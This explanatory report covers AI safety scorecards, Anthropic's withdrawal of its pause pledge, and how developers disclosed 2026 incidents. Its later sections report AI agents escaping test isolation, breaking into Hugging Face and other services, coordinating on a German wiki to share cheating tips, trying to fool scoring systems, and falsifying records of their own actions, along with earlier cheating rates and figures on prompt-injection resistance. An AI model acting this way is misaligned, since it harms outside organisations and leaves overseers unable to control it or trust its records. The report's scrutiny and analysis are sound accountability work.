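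Real companies have come close to this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that OpenAI had done so only after the press revealed its restrictive non-disparagement terms. Meta's case in 2026 shows why the third indicator is needed. The institute thought Meta's written policy was reasonably good but that the company undermined it by suppressing dissent.

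Publishing even a weak policy has some value. Before they speak up, employees can see how little protection they have, and critics can point to the clause they want the company to change.

### How far to trust the scores

Stanford's index provides good evidence for an objection many companies would raise, that scorecards reward paperwork. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those that did not, and scores rose by almost 10 points on average after companies saw their first results and replied. A firm with enough staff to answer questionnaires can therefore gain points without making any model safer. But Wan and colleagues also compared scores on six questions that depend on publicly available material, such as published code or terms of use. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of 6 and the others 3.5, so part of the gap in overall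 scores reflects a real difference in openness.

FLI tries to grade what companies do, but it relies mainly on public documents and has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. A company that takes careful precautions in secret could therefore get the same grade as one that takes none.

Testing the models directly avoids some of this. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the start-up Gray Swan measured how often models cheat to get a good score on a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, two recent Claude models 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. But two of Google's larger models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, following them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. The results for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI roughly matched their FLI grades,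 while Google's depended heavily on the model and the test. Such tests can't show whether a company would delay a dangerous release, so they can't replace questions about its policies.

Publishing these documents can also have consequences for a developer. The Midas Project was able to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own rules over GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had published both the rules and a system card.

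Graders' views are a bigger problem for FLI than for Stanford. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and OpenAI subpoenaed it during the Musk lawsuit. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which OpenAI also subpoenaed. Companies gain credit for answering FLI's survey and for endorsing an FLI-organised statement that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could lose credit for rejecting that ban even if it had good reasons. Stanford's researchers have outside ties too. Kevin Klyman joined Google in October 2025, although the paper states that the team had already settled the scores and that he took no further part.

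FLI publishes the evidence its experts used, so a company can point to anything that is wrong or missing. The choice of experts also doesn't seem to have determined the order of the companies. Stanford's index, which uses narrower questions, agrees with FLI's experts in ranking Anthropic first among the five main US developers, Meta fourth and xAI last. The two indexes differ only on whether Google or OpenAI comes second. This agreement supports the ranking more than the grades, because another panel might also have put Anthropic ahead but given it a B or a D.

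Companies also argue that full disclosure would help attackers or rivals. Google told Stanford's researchers that exact figures for computing power, combined with a model's size and design, could reveal trade secrets and help people reverse-engineer its models. It also warned that details of its training data could help someone poison that data. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions by saying that the information was proprietary.

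These arguments are reasonable for some of the questions. IBM disclosed almost everything, but it estimated that its model cost about $10 million to build, so it probably had fewer secrets worth stealing than Google did. The arguments are much weaker for the three safety questions that Google failed. Naming Apollo Research as a tester reveals almost nothing useful to a competitor, and a company can report that a model has become better at hacking without explaining how to use it for an attack. Anthropic and Google both earned the point for describing how they protect their models from theft, which suggests that some disclosure is possible even about security.

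Developers could also give sensitive details to regulators and publish only a summary, as EU rules allow. Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices* warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments already favour private disclosure, and argues that this cannot build the trust that public information does. In the Gemini case, AISI knew when it had received the model, but the public waited five months to learn that this was after the release.

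## Anthropic's pause pledge and the limits of voluntary commitments

A developer can disclose in a system card that a model is dangerous and still release it. A safety framework can commit the developer to holding such a model back, at least on paper. Anthropic published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023, and promised in it to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 the company withdrew that promise and made narrower ones that depend on what its competitors do.

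### The promise of 2023

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. The levels were loosely based on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could build models faster than it could put the required safeguards in place.

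Anthropic pledged to test a model for dangerous capabilities each time the model's effective computing power, a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips, grew fourfold. It designed the tests to trigger before the model reached the next level. If a test triggered and the security measures for that level were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and check for a false alarm. If the alarm was real, it would not resume until the measures were in place. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. When it announced the policy, Anthropic described such pauses as temporary.

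Competitors hardly figured in this version. Anthropic said in a footnote that another company's dangerous model would not justify a dangerous model of its own. It allowed itself to loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

The company widened this exception in the policy's second version, in October 2024, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic might now lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic kept this clause, also in a footnote, in version 2.2 of May 2025, the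 last before the rewrite.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards are now among its recommendations for the industry.

| Subject | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | No general duty to pause |
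| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Same duty to pause | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while Anthropic has a significant lead |
| All close competitors are careful | Same duty to pause | Match their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor is careless | May lower safeguards (from 2024, without an extreme emergency) | No duty to delay |
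| A competitor has one better safeguard | No rule | Make a significant effort to match it if the cost is similar, but not necessarily delay |
| Security against theft by states | Expected of Anthropic at higher levels | Recommended for the industry |
| AI research | From 2025, a threshold at the work of an entry-level researcher | A threshold at doubling the pace of AI progress |

The two delay clauses apply only to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The clause about a lead also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The clause about careful competitors requires strong evidence that every company with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, so the clause does not apply if even one of them cannot. Anthropic itself judges whether these conditions are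 met.

This leaves out a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is roughly the situation in late 2026. In November, one capability ranking had models from Anthropic and Google together at the top. In July, the Future of Life Institute, which also criticised Anthropic for weakening its pledge, gave xAI an F.

The change to the AI research threshold came at a convenient time for Anthropic. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 turned that duty into a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and Williams and Freund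 stress that the company lowered none of the safeguards already in place.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reading

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused and others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism quoted Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

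Anthropic (2026) also found that its thresholds were much vaguer in practice than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they were safe, but the tests were not strong enough evidence to persuade governments that the models were dangerous. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that newer models are released before they finish. Some of the highest safeguards may also be impossible for any company to achieve. The research organisation RAND describes security that could stop the most capable states as "currently not possible".

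Williams and Freund, who write for the research centre GovAI, add that the old policy gave Anthropic a strong reason to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, even if it had, because admitting it could force a ruinous pause.

Critics object mostly to what Anthropic had led people to believe. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic wrote that it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion of the rewrite, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied that there was probably some truth in this but that he had seen few specifics about who had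 promised what. He added that his own writing on such policies had generally discussed escape clauses.

Both sides can cite Anthropic's wording. The escape clause had been public since the 2024 update, so anyone who had read the footnotes by 2026 would have known the pledge was conditional. But in its summary of that update, Anthropic said it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards, and didn't mention the wider exception. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

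A harder objection from the same discussion is that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Anthropic's earlier revisions support this. In 2023 it promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, but it dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before it first activated ASL-3 safeguards. In May 2025 it also decided that those safeguards did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. A forum post that month was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Each change may have been sensible, and Anthropic recorded both in its changelog, but both lowered a requirement shortly before the company had to meet it.

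### What the Risk Reports and Roadmap add

Version 3.0 replaces the pause with more disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal model that adds significant risk, including any that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Unlike a system card, the report must assess the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it.

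Anthropic may also decide that the risk from the whole industry is high but go ahead because its own share of that risk is small. In that case it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to obtain regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body the company consults on policy changes, must approve the report.

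The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report and may publish their criticism. In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request a review and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. This is an improvement, because version 3.0 only required Anthropic to consult the Trust about that choice.

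The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable, not "hard commitments". Within six weeks of publishing it, the company reported that it had met two: launching research projects on unconventional security methods and finishing an internal report on how its data retention affects its safeguards. Launching a project is much easier than making a model hard to steal, and Anthropic has since replaced the research goal with more detailed ones. The Roadmap lets outsiders see whether the company is working on a problem, though Anthropic sets the goals and judges its own progress. Anthropic deals with California's SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so missing a Roadmap goal would probably not break that law.

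Under the new system, Anthropic could publish a report concluding that the risk was unacceptably high and release the model anyway. Williams and Freund expect this to alarm people much less than a pause would have. They disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and thought an honest weak promise was better than a strong one it would break.

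### Why a lone promise is unstable

Anthropic's reasoning applies to any developer that promises to stop by itself. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A pause long enough to matter costs a developer customers, investment and staff.
2. Its competitors will not stop just because it does.
3. The danger to the public comes from all the developers together, so a lone pause removes only part of it and may shift work to less careful companies.
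4. When the time comes to pause, the developer will therefore have both selfish and public-spirited reasons to continue.
5. It wrote the promise and can rewrite it, and the damage to its reputation will cost less than the pause.

If all of this is true, the developer will abandon its promise before it takes effect. Competitors can foresee that, so the promise gives them little reason to restrain themselves.

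A two-week pause would cost a large company little, but waiting years for security that could stop a hostile state might ruin it. Competitors do respond to each other's promises. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed it. But the promise they copied required almost no sacrifice at the time. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

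The claim that pausing alone could increase public danger is the easiest for a company to abuse. Suppose five developers each add two percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, about 10% in total. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 8%. But if its customers and researchers move to a reckless competitor, whose share rises from two points to five, the risk rises to 11%. Anthropic's argument depends on something like the second case, but its policy includes no estimate of how much risk would shift to competitors. A pause by a leading developer might also frighten governments into acting, which would lower every developer's share.

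Anthropic's conduct fits the last step. It rewrote the policy "before we reach these higher levels", and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's summary of TIME's report. The damage to its reputation did not visibly hurt its business, since Reuters put its annualised revenue above $65 billion by the end of July.

### Who paused in 2026

Several developers did stop work or hold back a model in 2026.

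| Developer | What it stopped or held back | How long | Did its framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | From April, with access for selected organisations | No |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks in summer | No |
| OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks in August | Possibly |
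| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Possibly |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | From late September, with no end date | Possibly |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved before its planned October release | Unclear |
| Meta | A Muse model | Unclear | Unclear |

*Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's August pauses, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes Anthropic's summer pause. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September halt. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg attributed Meta's delay to safety and security concerns but suggested that the industry as a whole need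 not slow down.

Anthropic's policy could not have required either of the company's decisions, because version 3.0 has no threshold for cyberattacks and its delay clauses did not apply. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it.

OpenAI is the best candidate for a company that followed a written rule. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework requires it to halt development of a model at the "Critical" risk level until it has specified strong enough safeguards. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level for hacking, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. The rule may have required some of this, but OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, which gave the company ample reason to stop even without the rule.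 OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later.

These cases show that a company can stop while its competitors continue. Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model two days after the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But most pauses of known length lasted only weeks, and several followed failures that could expose the company to lawsuits or official investigations, so stopping was partly in its own interest. A pledge like Anthropic's in 2023 would matter most when nothing had yet gone wrong and the pause might last a year. OpenAI's open-ended halt in September came closest, but Gray Swan has since tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

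The US government also halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June, and it needed no promise from the company to do so.

### The escape clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 also lets the company relax its requirements in response to a competitor, but only after another frontier developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's old clause could apply earlier, when a competitor was about to cross a threshold. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

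Google DeepMind's clause is looser. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company warned that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. It named no event that would trigger this and did not promise to announce it. Because the whole framework is conditional, the company may never need to announce an exception that critics could examine.

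Even OpenAI's conditions could allow standards to fall. If each developer only has to stay above its most careless competitor, the minimum drops whenever that competitor gets worse. Each developer could also truthfully claim that relaxing its own standards added little to the total risk, even if the combined effect was large. The argument for these clauses is that leaving them out makes a retreat like Anthropic's more likely, and that a developer should set the terms of an exception before it is under pressure to use it.

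### Promises that companies make together

A joint promise might solve the problem by restraining competitors at once. Developers have made three prominent ones, but none has an enforcement body.

In the White House commitments of 2023, companies promised to test their models before release with help from outsiders, protect the models from theft, and publish reports on them, but they did not promise to pause. The government appointed nobody to check compliance, so outsiders can verify only what companies publish, such as system cards. The commitments set no penalty for breaking them. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, but suing over a broken safety pledge is largely untested.

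The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies initially signed in Seoul in 2024, went further. Signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The promise makes no exception for cases where competitors are less careful, so version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy seems hard to reconcile with it. Anthropic could reply that each company chooses its own thresholds, and no institution has the authority to settle the disagreement. When British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the consequences were an open letter, press coverage and a late answer about outside testers.

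On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. It has four layers, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Each company should monitor its models during training and use for risks including hacking and biological and chemical threats. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should do the same. An independent committee of the board should then review both sets of findings and make sure the company fixes any problems.

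Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. It also names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*), although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor, give it a narrow task and still claim to have kept its word. Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*) sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and reasonably asks who will audit the auditors, though her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

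The accord could still improve on the earlier promises, because an auditor with inside access can find problems that a reader of system cards can't. But the auditors' reports go to each company's own board, not to the public or the other signatories. OpenAI would not learn from these reports whether xAI's controls work, and Anthropic would not get the "strong evidence" about its competitors that its policy requires before it must match them.

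## How developers disclosed the 2026 incidents with AI agents

The White House accord relies on each company to find its own failures and report them to its board. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each had to decide what to tell people outside the company after incidents with their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In the most serious cases, agents broke into other organisations' computers during their developers' tests. The companies differed in how quickly they disclosed the incidents, and sometimes someone else disclosed them first.

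### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It meant to keep the agents separate from each other and off the internet, but they got around both restrictions. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for information that would help them pass the test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

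| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an internal system fails, then repairs the system and resumes testing |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
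| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| July 20 or 21 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| July 28 | OpenAI says that its agents also used accounts on four other services |
| August 5 | OpenAI describes the message board at Black Hat, a security conference |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside reviewers publish their reports |

OpenAI told the public about its role just one day after discovering it, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack and may have helped OpenAI identify the culprit. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and found they already had been. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said only that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. Both accounts can be true, because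 OpenAI could have noticed strange activity on its own network before it knew whom the activity had harmed.

It is harder to say when OpenAI first knew that its agents were escaping their limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on August 10 that staff had failed to notice for weeks. OpenAI later said that one team saw some of the activity in late May, but that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the activity as warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

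In its July 21 statement, OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated" and did not mention the May activity or the July 5 incident. The public learned about the earlier activity 15 days later at Black Hat, and got a full account three weeks after that. OpenAI had labelled its first findings preliminary and may not yet have connected the events. But its security staff had dealt with a failure of the same system only two weeks before the statement, which therefore gave readers too favourable an impression of the controls.

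On July 28 OpenAI disclosed more victims. It said that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services, and a few more during other tests, but it did not name the services. According to headlines collected by the AI Incident Database, Reuters reported the same day that the agents had compromised a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company.

### The German wiki

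OpenAI was much less open about an earlier incident, in which its agents took over pages of DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki. The agents used the pages for roughly two months to exchange tips on cheating in tests. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story in September.

Independent researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. About half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. The site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had found the pages and shut the agents down. Their evidence is circumstantial, but unnamed employees also told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that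 executives had pressed them to keep quiet.

OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but the denial did not cover a claim about executives. It did not say when it learned of the incident. It argued that the wiki case resembled behaviour it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such events.

The first argument is partly right. On August 26, OpenAI had written that agents sometimes left notes for each other on outside systems during training, and had illustrated this with an invented web address. Other researchers could learn from this how the models behaved, but not that agents had filled a real website with thousands of messages or that its moderators had been trying to remove them.

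The wiki incident also makes an earlier refusal by OpenAI look worse. After the Hugging Face attack, House Democrats Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked the company whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said it refused to answer.

### The other incidents

The table compares the main incidents. A dash means that there is no confirmed date or first source.

| Incident | Occurred | Company knew | Told those affected | Told a government | Public learned | Who spoke first |
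|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 or 21 | – | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI and the German wiki | About two months, into June | By June, researchers infer | – | EU, by September 7 | September | Reuters |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | June | August | September 10 | September 10 | – | – |
| OpenAI and US agencies' websites | Summer | – | By October 1 | By October 1 | Late September | OpenAI |
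| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | – | – | – | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Meta | – | – | – | – | August | Meta |
| Google | – | – | – | – | September | The press |

The Medicare case involved the online portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about the June incident in August but did not report it to the Australian government until September 10, a delay of between 10 and 40 days. The delay is hard to excuse as caution about an unfamiliar kind of event, because OpenAI had by then spent weeks investigating the Hugging Face attack and had publicly called it a warning to the world. An Australian hearing later took up the case.

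OpenAI handled the incidents involving US agencies better. In late September it disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI found this in a review of its models' past activity. A spokesman said the company had notified the organisations affected.

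Anthropic announced its incidents itself, nine days after OpenAI's first statement. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had got into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest of them in April. The public learned of the first case at least three months after it happened. How much of that delay Anthropic is responsible for depends on when it discovered the breaches. Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident.

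Meta disclosed a similar escape in August. Google confirmed its own case in September, but only after press reports. Judging by the order of events, OpenAI's disclosure may have led other companies to check their records or publish what they had already found. The number of incidents a developer announces is a poor measure of how reliable its agents are, because a company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will report more.

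### What METR and Redwood could see

OpenAI invited two nonprofits to examine the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack: METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The company had planned for two days but invited them back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data. The three reviewers took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

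METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers June 26 to July 13, a period OpenAI chose, and nearly all the records the reviewers read dated from July 7 or later. The report lists seven questions the reviewers agreed to answer, including which models took part, how the agents cooperated and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, and how good OpenAI's own investigation was.

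The review period left out some of the most important events. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's network until July 19, six days after the period ended. Greenblatt (2026), the reviewer from Redwood, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. They could therefore establish much of what the agents did during the attack, but not whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

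Within those limits, the reviewers had good access. They received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. At first OpenAI gave them only about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it supplied 1,196 from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. The reviewers estimated that they received slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board that week. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search the company's systems themselves.

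The reviewers added to OpenAI's July account that about 1,200 agents had been on the message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. OpenAI had said that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that most were trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. OpenAI also discussed this motive in its August report, which drew partly on the review.

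The third finding was that agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained some false entries. The reviewers found only small ones that were easy to spot. They saw no sign that agents had rewritten whole records, but could not rule it out. Any later investigation, including one by a regulator, will depend on records of this kind.

The reviewers had too much material to read themselves, so they used AI agents to search and summarise it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also responsible for roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. In one case the model failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. The reviewers said they had probably missed other errors and could not rule out that the model had lied.

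OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the review. In return, the reviewers could state whether it had removed anything important that they could not describe. They said it had not, except where marked in the text. However, OpenAI limited them to 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company had contained more than 100.

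Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that these terms made an independent investigation impossible. He compared the review to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and the investigators have a few days to read thousands of pages. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee now at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that outside experts get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers have secrets to protect. Critics have also questioned METR's independence because it relies on developers for access. These objections are good reasons not to treat the review as a judgement on OpenAI's conduct, though they do not make its findings wrong.

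A similar review may be harder next time, which would limit what companies can disclose about why their agents acted as they did. The reviewers could explain the agents' behaviour because the models had written out their reasoning in fairly readable form. OpenAI found in its own tests that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

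### Whether the companies had to report

The Hugging Face attack probably did not trigger the reporting duty in California's SB 53. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, says the incidents at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

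LawAI, a legal research group, thinks it is "far from clear" whether the law covers the Hugging Face attack. The attack could qualify only if the agents' conduct met the law's test for deceiving their developer. Snow spoke 16 days before the reviewers published evidence that agents had falsified records. That evidence could support a claim of deception, but the reviewers also found that the agents' deception was mostly aimed at an automated scoring system and rarely seemed aimed at people. New York's incident rule had not yet taken effect, so it did not apply.

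The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the most serious. On September 7 the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki, but it would not say when the report arrived. The researchers believe OpenAI knew about the wiki by June. If so, and if the duty to report applied, the deadline passed by mid-July. OpenAI may have filed the report as a precaution, since it is disputed how far the Act covers models still in development.

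At least one regulator received a report on an incident that OpenAI had not mentioned to the American public. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, asked whether the company had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training and testing for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. In 2024, OpenAI had opposed a different bill, SB 1047. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* misidentifies that bill as SB 53 and therefore describes OpenAI's proposal as a reversal.

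The proposal would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover the wiki incident, because anyone could edit the site and its pages were public. A law written in OpenAI's terms could therefore have allowed the company to keep quiet about the wiki incident, as it did.

### The official inquiries

Because developers had no clear duty to report incidents, American officials had to ask for information after the fact. On September 9 Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent OpenAI seven sets of questions and asked for answers by September 24. Blumenthal (2026) requested a list of every incident in which agents had escaped their limits, an explanation of why the company had not disclosed the use of other websites, and an account of anything it had withheld from METR and Redwood. He quoted an OpenAI employee who had told TIME that "related incidents have been happening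 for a while" inside the company.

In his letter, Blumenthal asked the right questions about disclosure but misdescribed part of the evidence. He wrote that agents had planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to avoid detection. According to Greenblatt, the agents that sacrificed themselves ended their own tasks early to gather information about the scoring system.

Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into the breach the same week, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, in an inquiry that an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30. Axios reported that the FTC inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it.

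At the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena covering the Hugging Face attack and other security incidents (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Unlike a senator's letter, a subpoena is legally binding. OpenAI had reportedly refused to answer the two House members, but it said it looked forward to providing the information covered by the subpoena.

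Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. He alleges that it tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, and that it misled the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit relies on public nuisance law and California's ban on unfair business practices, which are much older than SB 53 and don't depend on its definition of an incident. A state can therefore act against a developer even when its AI law does not apply, but California sued four months after the attack.

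Bonta also said that the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* does not explain how he counted them, and the total may include minor cases. Even so, it is far more than OpenAI disclosed in its July announcements.

### Credit, delay and the cost of candour

OpenAI deserves credit for some of what it did. It promptly identified its own agents as the attackers, though no American law clearly required it to. It later published a 37-page technical report and let outsiders publish 91 pages of their own, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic and Meta also announced their own incidents. If officials and the press punish companies that disclose incidents, others may conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

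OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found. There is some support for this, as METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI missed early signs of the escape matches what OpenAI published in August.

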